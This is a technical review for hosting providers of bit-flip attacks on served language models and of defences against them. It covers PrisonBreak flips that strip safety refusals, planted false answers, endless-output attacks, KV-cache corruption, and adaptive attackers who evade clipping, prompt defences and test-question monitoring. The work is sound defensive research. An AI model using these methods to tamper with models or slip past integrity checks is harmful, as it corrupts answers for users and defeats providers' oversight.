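Flips that merely wreck a model can carry over even better. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, searched three public language models for such flips, then flipped the same bits, one at a time, in nine models that answer questions about images, each built on one of the three. The attacker knows which language model is inside the victim but not the victim's weights, and gets no feedback from queries. These flips were simulated too.

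Of the 64 bits that a search method called AttentionBreaker selected in Mistral-7B, 62 each cut the model's accuracy by at least half when flipped. In each of the three image models built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the same bits had that effect. In Gemma-2-2B and its descendants, none of the bits AttentionBreaker selected had that effect, and the best of the other methods found only three to six that did. In these tests, the choice of base model mattered far more than whether the attacker had the victim's exact weights.

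Researchers considered this route before large language models were common. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) describes an attacker who finds sensitive weights in a public image classifier and flips bits in the same weights of a private model that a company built from it. In the experiments, the private models kept the first ten layers of the public one unchanged. Similarly, tenants who fine-tune language models with little compute often train a small set of added weights and leave the public ones unchanged, so the attacker knows most of the model exactly.

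### What Invisible Hands needs and achieves

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim to steer language models without knowing the models' gradients, data or weights. Most attacks rank the weights using gradients, which measure how much a small change to each weight would alter the model's error.

The attacker must know the victim's architecture and have the weights of a public model that shares it, but doesn't need the victim's own weights. The attacker runs public text through the public model, uses its weights and internal activity to pick a few candidates for a bit flip, and tests each one. Before flipping anything on the victim's machine, the attacker must also find where the victim's weights lie in memory, a step Almalky and colleagues leave to earlier attacks.

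Preparing an attack without gradients takes fewer computing resources. Almalky and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for Llama3-8B takes about 68 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than an A6000 has, and that their method uses an eighth to a tenth of the memory that earlier attacks did. It also needs only one search per model, whatever the victim uses the model for.

The tests covered six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, and used two collections of text for the model to predict and six sets of multiple-choice questions. In half precision, one bit flip was enough to break each of the four models with reported results. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU fell from 62 to 23 percent, slightly below the 25 percent that guessing would give. Qwen3-8B, with weights stored as 8-bit integers, took six flips and kept a little of its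 ability, falling from 83 to 38 percent on a set of easy science questions. By contrast, up to 100 random flips did no visible harm to Llama2-7B.

These results show sabotage more than steering. In their one test of steering, Almalky and colleagues tried to make a model answer "A" to every multiple-choice question. On Llama2-7B, one flip raised the share of "A" answers from 20 to 90 percent, and on Mistral-7B, ten flips raised it from 20 to 70 percent. The attacker needed ten questions from the test set, so the steering version does require data. They did not try to remove refusals or plant false answers.

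The largest gap in the evidence is that every reported test attacked the same model that the researchers had searched. The results therefore show that the same flips work across many tasks, but not that they work on a model with different weights. Almalky and colleagues write that the sensitive locations stay the same after fine-tuning, but they did not attack a fine-tuned model to check. They also report no attack on real hardware.

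Wang and colleagues provide a partial check by using the selection method from *Invisible Hands* to choose 64 bits in each of their three language models. One bit at least halved accuracy in Llama-2-7B, as did one in Mistral-7B, but none did in Gemma-2-2B. Few of the chosen bits worked, but an attacker can test every candidate on the stand-in and keep the one that does. One of the 64 bits also had this effect in each of the image models built on Mistral-7B, which supports the claim about fine-tuning for at least one family of models.

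### Fully private models

Almalky and colleagues argue that attackers can usually learn a deployed model's architecture from its published documentation. That is true of open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights secret can also leave the architecture out of its documentation, and an attacker who doesn't know the architecture doesn't know which public model could serve as a stand-in.

An attacker who knows the architecture may still have no useful stand-in model. The closest test is the pair of Vicuna models with separate pre-training, where the transferred bit flips produced only two more harmful answers. This is a single pair, but the explanation for the result is strong. Private pre-training probably protects well against an attacker who wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest intact.

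Protection against sabotage is less certain. The attack by Abumandour and colleagues, which requires the attacker to know only the model's architecture, worked on image and audio models. This result is a reason for caution about language models, but it doesn't prove that the attack would work on them.

Keeping the weights secret also protects a model only until someone copies them. *GPUBreach* showed that an attacker can read them from the memory of a vulnerable card. Replacing stolen weights means training the model again, which takes far longer than changing a stolen password. A quick fine-tune wouldn't restore much protection, because flips found on the stolen version would probably still work on the new one. The owner of a private model therefore has more reason than most tenants to insist on a GPU and host that no other customer uses.

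### A few examples in place of the training data

Keeping the training data secret does little to restrain an attacker, because the weights already contain what the model learned from the data. The attacker needs examples only to measure whether a candidate bit flip moves the model towards the desired behaviour.

PrisonBreak used 41 examples, each pairing a harmful request from HarmBench with a sample answer from an uncensored open model. Coalson and colleagues added 100 everyday prompts from a public collection, paired with the victim model's own replies, to check that ordinary answers stayed good. None of this data came from the victim model's training set.

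The researchers then repeated the attack on Llama2-7B with smaller sets. Any set of more than five examples gave an attack success rate above 85 percent. On Vicuna-7B v1.3, which has weaker safety training, five examples were enough for 87 percent. With so few examples, the result depended more on which ones they chose, so they used all 41 in the main experiment. The examples and the test requests both came from HarmBench, so the attack may succeed somewhat less often on very different requests.

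Attacks with other goals need similarly little data. In *BitHydra*, Yan and colleagues needed only four sample prompts to choose bit flips that made the model give overlong answers to all 100 test prompts.

The examples don't have to resemble the tenant's work either. *SBFA* (2025), which breaks a model with a single bit flip, used questions from MMLU to choose the flip and then tested the altered models on other tasks. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 89 to 0 percent at judging whether a text is positive or negative, and from 23 to 0 percent on school mathematics. Qwen3-8B's fell from 95 and 62 percent to 0 on the same tests. A hospital would not be protected against such a flip by hiding what it uses the model for.

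Some attacks use no data. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that selects which bits to flip by the size and position of the weights, without running the model. Two flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion weights, from 78 percent to 0. The attacker can read and write the weights, so this is a white-box attack even though it uses no data.

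Attackers can still choose bits more reliably with data. When Wang and colleagues tested single flips chosen by this data-free method, only one of 64 halved Mistral-7B's accuracy, and none did so on the other two language models. AttentionBreaker, which found 62 such bits on Mistral-7B, used 16 passages from a public collection of Wikipedia text that is free to download.

Private data could help an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer in a specialised task. To make a hospital's model sort certain patients' records into the wrong category, the attacker would need to know roughly what the records look like and which categories exist. They might need only a handful of realistic examples, as in the steering test in *Invisible Hands*, and could perhaps invent them. The hospital has good reasons to protect its records, but it shouldn't count this as a defence against bit flips.

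### Which secrets are worth keeping

Keeping pre-training private is the form of secrecy most likely to stop an attacker from making a precise change. Few tenants can afford to pre-train their own model, and those who can should keep the architecture private too. Other tenants benefit most from hiding which public model theirs is based on. Leaving its name out of documentation is easy, but the attacker may only need to send some queries to identify it, so a provider shouldn't relax other precautions because of it.

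An attacker targeting a private fine-tune can't test the bit flips on an exact copy first, which adds some uncertainty. If the victim is a public chatbot, the attacker can query it afterwards to see whether the flips worked, and try others if they didn't. Each further attempt takes more time on the shared machine and gives the provider another chance to notice.

The uncertainty could matter more on hardware with few weak cells. In the transfer tests, Coalson and colleagues assumed that every chosen bit would flip. Only two cells on their A6000 were useful, so an attacker there would need flips that both fit those cells and carry over to the private weights. The researchers tested these two limits only separately. Until someone tests them together, a provider should plan as if the attacker had the fine-tuned model's weights.

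## Weight clipping, Rotated Robustness and other changes to the model

Even if an attacker already knows which bits to flip, a provider can try to reduce the damage. Researchers have proposed training models to tolerate errors, limiting the values that weights can take, and spreading the influence of large values over many weights. The model usually belongs to a customer, so the provider can't choose freely among these methods.

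### What a provider can change in a customer's model

A customer who hosts a private model typically uploads the finished weights and keeps the training data, and developers of public models often release only the weights. A provider will therefore rarely have the training data for the models it serves, though this is an inference, not a published finding. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) says only that access to the original training data "may not be always feasible".

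The lack of data rules out most defences that retrain the model. Some of these restrict many weights to two possible values, so that a flip can't change them much. Another, Aegis, adds points where the network can stop early and give an answer before an error spreads. Coalson and colleagues point out that retraining a large language model takes a lot of computing and that designs made for image classifiers are hard to adapt. Retraining may also make the model worse. Yan and colleagues list four earlier defences that lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.1 percent.

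Some defences need only a sample of ordinary text. One is activation clipping, which limits the values that pass between a model's layers. Coalson and colleagues set these limits with part of Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, although *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) lists activation clipping among the methods that need training data. A provider could also use public text, but the limits might not suit a customer with unusual prompts.

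Whether the provider needs the owner's consent depends on their contract. The table is based on the assumption that the provider needs consent for any defence that could noticeably change an undamaged model's answers.

| Defence | What it changes | Data it needs | Owner's consent | New serving software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust retraining | The weights | Training data or a close substitute | Needed | Sometimes |
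| Aegis | The architecture | Training data or a close substitute | Needed | Yes |
| SafeDecoding | The choice of words in each answer | Examples for fine-tuning | Needed | Yes |
| Intention Analysis | The prompt | None | Needed | A small change |
| Ranger (activation clipping) | Extreme values between layers | Sample prompts | Advisable | Yes |
| Weight clipping | Weights outside their original range | None | Probably not needed | Yes |
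| Rotated Robustness | The form in which the server stores the weights | Sample text | Advisable | Yes |
| SANAI | The least important bits of some weights | None | Advisable | Yes |

### Four defences against PrisonBreak

Coalson and colleagues tested four defences with fairly low overhead against PrisonBreak, each on three models. They also tested three of the defences against an adaptive attacker, who accounts for the defence when searching for bits to flip. The table gives average attack success rates.

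| Defence | No defence | With the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 87.2% | 87.2% | Not tested |
| Weight clipping | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% |

Ranger had no effect on the average. It cuts off values that exceed those seen in ordinary use, but language models ordinarily produce some very large values, so its limits were probably too wide to catch the errors the attack caused.

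With weight clipping, before each answer, the server moves any weight that lies outside its layer's original range back to the nearest limit of that range. Suppose a layer's weights originally lay between -1 and 1, and a bit flip changed one of them from -0.109 to -7,168. Clipping would set it to -1, which is still wrong but far less harmful. Clipping reduced the original attack's success rate to about the rate for unaltered models.

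The adaptive attacker chose flips that kept every weight within its layer's range. This restored the success rate to between 64 and 79 percent, depending on the model. Clipping still lowered the success rate by about 17 points on average, but the altered models answered most harmful requests.

These tests let the attacker flip any bit, so clipping might do better on a card with few weak cells. On the A6000 in the hardware experiment, the only two useful cells switched a weight's leading exponent bit from 0 to 1. In half precision, that gives the weight a magnitude of at least 2, which is usually outside the layer's range. Clipping would have reduced the changes from both cells, though Coalson and colleagues did not test it on the card. This advantage would shrink as attackers found more usable cells, as *GPUThor* did on the same type of card.

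A provider can set up weight clipping without the customer's help, since the provider needs only the smallest and largest weight in each layer of the clean file. The server has to check all the weights before each answer, which should take about as long as generating one or two tokens (words or parts of words). Clipping adds little protection for models with 8-bit integer weights, which already can't leave a fixed range.

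SafeDecoding uses a fine-tuned, more cautious version of the model to steer the original towards safer answers. Even before the attacker adapted to this defence, the attack still worked on 73 percent of requests to Llama2-7B and 11 percent of requests to Llama3-8B. A provider would also have to create the cautious version and run it alongside the customer's model.

Intention Analysis adds an instruction to every prompt, telling the model to consider what the user wants before answering. With this defence, flipping the bits that PrisonBreak had chosen for ordinary prompts mostly stopped working, and on Llama2-7B none of the harmful requests succeeded. But an attacker who included the same instruction when searching for bits found others that worked almost as well as the original ones had without the defence.

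### How Rotated Robustness spreads an error

Because large incoming values amplify errors in the weights, Liu and Chen reduce the largest ones by mixing them with others. The current version of *Rotated Robustness* does this in four steps:

1. Before the model goes into service, the provider runs sample text through it and records the largest value on each input channel.
2. The provider constructs a rotation that mixes the channels and spreads the largest values most widely.
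3. The provider applies the matching rotation to the weights and stores the result.
4. While serving the model, the GPU rotates the incoming values before it multiplies them by the stored weights.

If X stands for the incoming values, W for the weights and Q for the rotation, the layer's output is

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

Qᵀ reverses Q, so the two rotations cancel out. The next table shows this for a layer with four channels. Each mixed value is half the sum of the four original values, with some signs reversed. The first mixed value is (6 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 3.1.

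| Channel | Original value | Original weight | Mixed value | Mixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | -0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 3.06 in both cases. But if a flip adds 1 to a weight, the output could change by 6 in the original layer and by at most 3.1 in the mixed layer.

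The benefit grows with the number of channels, because spreading a single large value evenly over n channels divides it by the square root of n. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest value was 141, which would contribute about 3 to each channel if spread over 2,048 channels.

The rotation makes some flips worse. On channel 2 of the example, the same error changes the output by 3.1 after the rotation, up from 0.2. The rotation keeps the total of the squared values the same, so it evens out the damage that different flips can do instead of reducing the damage from every flip. This still helps against an attacker who can make only a few flips and depends on finding the most damaging ones.

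The outputs are identical only in exact arithmetic. After rotating the weights, the provider has to round them to 8-bit integers again, which changes the results slightly. In the first version of their paper, Liu and Chen claimed a mathematical guarantee that accuracy would not change, but in the current one they measure the effect of rounding instead. The effect appears to be small, based on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The ordinary 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B scored 5.18, and the rotated version scored 5.20 even after 30 hostile bit flips.

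### How well the rotation held up

Liu and Chen tested eight language models with simulated bit flips. In 1,000 trials with random errors, none of the rotated models they tested exceeded a perplexity of 100, the study's threshold for failure. They then used a search that repeatedly picked the most damaging flip it could find, up to 100 flips.

| Model | Perplexity before attack, without rotation | Rotated, after 50 flips | Rotated, after 100 flips |
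|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 64.84 | 139.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 6.35 | 6.84 |

The two larger models hardly changed, whereas five flips raised the perplexity of an unprotected Llama-2-7B to 6,720 in the paper's first version. The rotated Qwen2.5-7B also stayed close to its normal accuracy on three sets of questions after 100 flips. OPT-125M, a very small model, eventually failed.

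Protection depends on which channels the rotation mixes most. When Liu and Chen assigned the channels at random, with the same computational overhead, 100 bit flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity above 180,000.

QuaRot is a rotation method designed to make models easier to compress. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it protected accuracy about as well as Rotated Robustness, but it eventually failed on the smallest models. A provider that already uses QuaRot for compression may therefore have some protection against bit flips.

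All these attacks tried to wreck the model. Liu and Chen did not test whether a rotation stops an attacker from removing refusals or planting false answers. Those attacks change particular behaviours and may not depend on the largest incoming values, so the results may not carry over to them. The 8-bit format may also account for some of the protection, as it did when Coalson and colleagues tested PrisonBreak.

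### The test with an attacker who knows the rotation

Liu and Chen tested the defence against an attacker who knows the weights, the rotation and every other setting. They started with one bit flip that ruins the unprotected model and calculated how many bits the attacker would have to change in the rotated model to cause the same error.

| Model | Unprotected | FaR | Rotated Robustness | QuaRot |
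|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | 1 | 1,906 | 2,714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 6,133 | 12,341 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 6 | 12,197 | 12,264 |

FaR, an earlier defence, reroutes connections so that the model depends less on the most important ones. It added almost no protection against an attacker who knows the new routes.

The figures for the two rotations measure only how hard it is to recreate an error that the defence was built to prevent. A sensible attacker would instead search the rotated model for a new weakness. The paper's first version called its figure of more than 17,000 flips physically impossible to achieve, while the current version gives lower figures and warns that they are not a minimum for every possible attack. The search with up to 100 flips is a better guide, because Liu and Chen ran it separately on each protected model.

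Even that search could change only the 8-bit weights in the model's main layers. The rotation doesn't protect the embeddings, which turn words into numbers, or the normalisation settings, which keep values at a steady scale. It also doesn't protect the scale factors that convert 8-bit integers back into ordinary numbers. Abumandour and colleagues' attack targets numbers like these, and an attacker who knows about the rotation would probably do the same.

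A provider that uses Rotated Robustness therefore needs to protect these parts in another way. Apart from the embeddings, they take up little memory, so checking them often against a clean copy should add little overhead.

### Memory, speed and upkeep

Liu and Chen tested the rotation with four models on an H200, a recent NVIDIA server GPU. The protected weights took up 0.1 to 0.6 percent more memory. Reading a prompt took 5.2 to 14.1 percent longer, and generating each token took 0.5 to 9.8 percent longer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rotation added about 6 megabytes of memory, 6.1 percent to the time for reading a prompt and 4.8 percent to the time for generating each token.

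Rotated Robustness slows a model about as much as ECC does, but ECC doesn't require changes to each model. A provider should therefore turn on ECC first. The rotation makes more sense as an addition for valuable models, or on cards without ECC.

The provider would also have to prepare each model separately and repeat the work whenever a customer uploads a new version. This is manageable for a few popular models but harder for thousands of private fine-tunes.

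### Repairing or shielding the most sensitive weights

Another approach, SANAI by Rahaman and colleagues, uses error correction to repair the most important weights without taking up more memory. It protects the four most significant bits of each weight in the most sensitive layers and hides the check bits in the least significant bits of weights in other layers. A secret key determines where the check bits go and which weights the code groups together.

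For language models, each group contains 12 weights, and the code can repair up to 12 wrong bits per group. An attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most one error per weight, so the code can repair any number of such flips across the protected layers. To defeat the code, an attacker must cause at least 13 errors in one group without knowing which weights belong to it.

Rahaman and colleagues tested ten language models with up to 13 billion weights. In one test, SANAI fully repaired a model with eight billion weights after an attacker who had adapted to the defence flipped 1.17 million bits. In another, an attack lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 70 to 37 percent, and SANAI restored it to 70. An attacker who knew how the code worked needed 23 times as many errors as on an unprotected model to do the same damage.

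The main weakness is the assumption that errors occur only in the protected layers and leave the hidden check bits intact. A Rowhammer attacker could also target the layers that hold the check bits. The method can protect at most about 48 percent of a model before the other layers run out of room for check bits. The claim that checking adds no delay comes from a circuit design for a small custom processor, and a provider can't add that circuit to an NVIDIA GPU.

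A simpler idea is to protect only the bits an attacker would choose, which Yao and colleagues also tested in *DeepHammer*. Almalky and colleagues protected the weights their search had found in Mistral-7B, then searched again. Over three rounds, the attack needed more and more flips to break the model.

That worked against sabotage, but *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports much weaker protection against an attack on agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when a defender knew exactly which bits it would target and blocked up to 100 of them. Large models seem to have too many other bits an attacker could target for shielding a short list to be enough.

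### Should a provider assume that the attacker knows the defence?

The results for PrisonBreak are a strong reason to do so. Intention Analysis looked like the best of the four defences until the attacker added one instruction to the search. An attacker can make that kind of change without the provider seeing it. The attacker may learn about the defence from a published paper, the provider's documentation or a former employee. They could also rent the same service and study how it treats their own model.

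Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Liu and Chen cited it in the first version of their paper to justify assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the rotation.

One objection to tests with adaptive attackers is that they can make the attacker unrealistically strong. Coalson and colleagues' adaptive attacker could flip every chosen bit, which a real attacker with few weak memory cells could not do. Many attackers will also reuse published methods without adapting them. A defence with little overhead can stop those attacks, so weight clipping may be worth using.

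Still, a provider shouldn't rely on a defence just because it stops an attacker who has never heard of it. It is safest to assume that the attacker knows the method but not a value that the provider chooses at random and keeps secret. *ObfusBFA* makes this assumption. It uses secret random numbers to insert dummy operations that shift the positions of sensitive bits in memory, so flips aimed at the old positions land more or less at random.

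Rotated Robustness is harder to keep secret. The provider calculates the rotation from the model and some sample text, so an attacker with the same public model could probably calculate a similar one. The server must also keep a description of the rotation in memory to process each request. Liu and Chen don't rely on secrecy, and their defence should be judged on how it performs when the rotation isn't secret.

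A provider could instead add secret random choices to the rotation and change them at each reload. The stored weights would then differ from the public copy, and an attacker's list of bits to flip would soon be out of date. This might make it harder to change a specific behaviour, though nobody has shown that it works against PrisonBreak.

Rotating the weights wouldn't stop an attacker who can read the GPU's memory, as in *GPUBreach*, because that attacker could copy both the rotated weights and the description of the rotation. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also describes how an attacker can undo some disguises of this kind by putting the weights back into a standard order.

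## Output monitoring and checksums: finding an altered model

No defensive change to a model blocks every attack, so a provider also needs a way to detect and replace an altered model. The provider can monitor the model's answers for signs of damage or compare the data in memory with a clean copy. How well monitoring works depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### What each attack does to the answers

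Attacks on language models differ greatly in how visible their effects are. *SBFA* wrecks the model with a single bit flip. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes it give wrong answers in fluent language, and Guo and colleagues plant false answers to chosen questions. *BitHydra* and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keep the model from ending its answers.

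| Attack | Headline result | Were the flips simulated? | Would monitoring of ordinary answers notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA (collapse) | One flip cut accuracy to zero on two tests, for all seven 16-bit models | Yes | Yes, almost at once |
| SilentStriker (fluent wrong answers) | 50 flips cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 65.7% to 7.6% | Yes | Not if it checks only fluency |
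| TFL (chosen false answers) | 3 to 14 flips planted two false answers in each of three models | Unclear | Hardly ever |
| BitHydra (endless answers) | 1 to 4 flips made 90–100% of answers reach the length limit, on ten models | Yes, in the main tests | Yes, from answer lengths |
| Groundhog (endless answers) | Answers grew by 5,912% on average | This figure involved no flips | Yes, from answer lengths |

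A collapsed model is the easiest kind of altered model to notice. After the bit flip in *SBFA*, the models scored zero on four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, so they had evidently stopped giving usable answers. A filter for repetitive or improbable text should catch such a model within a few answers.

The altered weight itself is harder to find, because the attack uses only flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range. In a layer whose weights lie between -1 and 1, for example, flipping the sign of 0.5 gives -0.5, which a scan for extreme values would miss and weight clipping would leave unchanged.

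Answers that run until they reach the length limit are also easy to notice. Nine of the ten models in *BitHydra* normally gave answers averaging 206 to 385 tokens, and the attack pushed nearly all answers to the limit of 2,048. Providers that charge by the token already count tokens, so they could set an alarm on the share of answers that reach the limit. The difference in length was smaller for the tenth model, a small reasoning model whose answers normally averaged 1,117 tokens.

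The wording of an overlong answer is less revealing than its length. In *BitHydra*, Yan and colleagues change only the weights that set the score of the token that ends an answer. If tokens i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the model's probabilities for them have the ratio

P(i) / P(j) = e^(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The score of the ending token does not appear in this ratio, so the model's preferences among all other tokens stay the same. The answer should read normally up to the point where it ought to have stopped. An attack that made answers only a fifth longer would be much harder to notice, but *BitHydra* aims for the maximum length and does not test this.

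Groundhog targets mixture-of-experts models. These models split some layers into parallel parts called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. Lin and colleagues found that a few experts are active mainly when the model is about to end an answer. Flipping bits in the router can keep it from choosing those experts.

The 5,912 percent rise, to about 60 times the normal length, came from switching experts off directly, which Lin and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what flips could achieve. Very short normal answers also inflate the figure. When one model sorted news stories into categories, its output grew by about 38,100 percent under a limit of 1,024 tokens, so its normal answers must typically have been two or three tokens long.

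### Fluent errors and planted answers

To prepare SilentStriker, the attacker collects the model's normal answers to two simple questions and picks out the words that carry the content, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas". The attacker then searches for bit flips that make those words less likely while keeping the text easy to predict. One altered model named Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain. When Xu and colleagues dropped the requirement for predictable text, accuracy fell to zero but the output became mostly gibberish.

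Llama-3.1-8B's score for natural language fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100, but the scoring was very lenient. Xu and colleagues told the judge, GPT-4o, to be generous and to ignore whether answers were correct or coherent. A score between 60 and 80 could include meaningless text. When asked for the boiling point of water, one altered model replied that it was "hoping for something like 0.7C or 1.2C", which would show a person that something was wrong even if a fluency filter missed it.

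Planted answers are even harder to find. Guo and colleagues made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. A provider monitoring ordinary traffic would find out only if someone asked one of those questions and complained about the answer.

Plausible falsehoods are also easier to plant than absurd ones. In one test, planting the two answers above took four flips, while planting two invented ones, "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", took 32. The attack with the invented answers also did more damage elsewhere, leaving the model with a reading comprehension score of 52 percent, compared with 76 percent after the other attack.

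Attacks that planted plausible false answers still left signs of tampering. After the main attacks, the three models scored between 36 and 52 percent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Xu and colleagues measured 71 to 75 percent for unaltered 8-bit versions of the same models. The two groups may have run the test differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that planting two false answers damaged much of the models' stored knowledge.

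It is unclear how far these results apply to real memory. Guo and colleagues found about 5.5 million bits that could flip in a Rowhammer setup with 8 gigabytes of DDR3, but they do not say which results came from that setup. Qwen3-8B needs about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so the whole model could not have fit in that machine's memory.

### Test questions with known answers

A provider can also send the model test questions and compare its replies with those of a clean copy. This would reveal some changes that are hard to notice in ordinary traffic. SilentStriker raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on a fixed collection of Wikipedia text from 19.5 to 60.4, far more than normal variation. A trivia quiz might reveal the side effects of planted answers, and a few harmful requests would probably reveal PrisonBreak.

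Comparing replies word for word is more sensitive but can cause false alarms. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the mix of requests can slightly change the arithmetic results. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) reports that changing the batch altered 11 percent of a model's answers to programming problems, although none of them became wrong. When the batches stayed the same and no bits were flipped, every answer matched. A provider should therefore send its test questions in the same batch every time.

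An attacker who knows which questions the provider uses to check the model can search for bit flips that leave their answers unchanged. Guo and colleagues used public test questions this way to limit side effects. The provider should keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, but no list can cover every false answer an attacker might plant.

### Flips in the key-value cache

A model can also give wrong answers when its weights are intact, because a bit can flip in the key-value cache, which temporarily stores intermediate results. Many requests to a service begin with the same hidden instructions, called the system prompt. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, computes the results for this shared beginning once, stores them in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses them for every request that starts with it.

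In their first study, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to flip each of the 16 bits of a value stored in one of these shared blocks in turn, in 2,400 trials with Qwen3-8B. For 13 of the 16 bits, the answers almost always stayed coherent. The share of requests whose answers changed ranged from 20 percent for the least significant bit to 92 percent for the leading exponent bit. The effect did not fade over 100 further requests.

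A changed answer can still be correct, so Yamamoto and Matsuura measured in their later study how often the change did harm. They again used software to flip bits in Qwen3-8B, this time either the largest bit of the mantissa or the sign bit of a value at 30 random places in the shared blocks. They counted each flip applied to each question as one draw, which gave 188,340 draws, all on questions that the model had answered correctly before the flip. The table gives the main results for the mantissa bit, and those for the sign bit were similar.

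| Task | Changed, per 1,000 correct answers | Made wrong, per 1,000 correct answers | Harmful share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 130 | 2.9 | 0.023 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 640 | 38 | 0.060 |
| Trivia questions | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.59 |

The share of changes that were harmful was highest for trivia, but changes there were rare. A trivia answer is usually a few words long, so a change is likely to affect the fact itself, whereas a changed program can still be correct because there are many ways to write it. Some of the trivia errors came from automatic scoring, which rejected "Tamar River" when the expected answer was "Tamar". When the researchers judged the trivia answers themselves, the share was 0.47. Multiple-choice reasoning lost by far the most correct answers.

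A small disturbance can produce wrong answers that look like ordinary errors. In these tests, the model always output the most likely next token, so a slight change in its calculations matters only where two tokens are almost equally likely. One different token can then change everything that follows. The new wording usually leads to the same answer on questions the model answers reliably, but on others it may lead to a mistake the model would sometimes have made anyway.

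To test this explanation, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the undamaged model answer each question 16 times with some randomness. Trivia questions it sometimes got wrong made up 11 percent of the draws but all 204 of the harmful ones. In multiple-choice reasoning, questions it sometimes got wrong made up half of the draws and 627 of the 659 harmful ones.

A format check would catch some of the damage, because in 303 of the harmful multiple-choice draws the model never marked the end of its answer as instructed. The other harmful answers had the expected form. Even a provider that graded every answer would have trouble noticing the change, because changing the batch alone made 1.5 percent of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8 percent after a flip.

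In a fourth task, the system prompt forbade medical advice. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model refused a request but then made a medical claim, for example that redness can indicate an infection. All these cases came from two requests written for the study, so they show only that a flip can weaken such a rule.

A provider that checks only the weights would miss all these errors, because the weights never changed. Providers should still check the weights first, because no one has shown a physical bit flip in a long-lived shared block. Yamamoto and Matsuura do cite one in the short-lived cache of a single request on an A6000. vLLM's maintainers declined a proposed fix because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

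The danger would grow the longer a block stays in use. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from one large cloud provider in which requests reused system-prompt blocks for up to 1,200 minutes. At five requests a second, a service would read a damaged block 360,000 times in that period.

### Checksums for cached blocks

The fix that vLLM's maintainers declined would have vLLM compute a checksum when it finishes a shared block and store the checksum with the block's records in main memory. Before each reuse, vLLM would compute the checksum again. If the two differed, it would discard the block and recompute the contents from the prompt. A bit flip between the check and the GPU's read could still affect one batch of requests, but the next check would catch it.

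In the first study, this method caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms. The model generated 13.80 tokens a second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference the researchers attribute to measurement noise. But they ran the test with one request at a time, on a machine where the main processor and the GPU share memory. On an ordinary GPU server, the data would have to travel to the main processor for each check.

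That traffic could be significant. Each block of Qwen3-8B's cache is about 2.25 mebibytes. A system prompt of 1,600 tokens fills 100 blocks, so checking all 100 for each of 20 requests a second would move about 4.7 gigabytes a second. The provider could avoid this by computing the checksums on the GPU, or by checking at intervals instead of before every request.

The server could also discard and recompute the cached blocks every few minutes, which limits the damage without checksums but makes the GPU repeat some work. vLLM has an option to restrict each shared copy to one user or group of users. Fewer people then receive damaged answers, but this doesn't reveal a bit flip.

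### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

Checksums can also detect changes to the weights. Before the service starts, the provider computes a reference checksum for each part of the model from a clean file. While the service runs, the provider regularly computes checksums from the weights in memory and compares them with the reference checksums. Normal serving never changes the weights, so any difference means a memory error, an attack or a mistake in the checking program. If the server converts the weights to another format when it loads them, the provider must compute the reference checksums from the converted version.

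The provider should compute the trusted checksums on a separate machine when the customer uploads the model, and keep them there, rather than compute them from the server's cached copy. If an attacker had already altered that copy, the altered weights would pass every later check.

A sum of the weights would be too weak a checksum, because an attacker could raise one 8-bit weight by 64 and lower another by 64 without changing the total. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which the cache study used, makes it practically impossible to find changes that leave the checksum the same.

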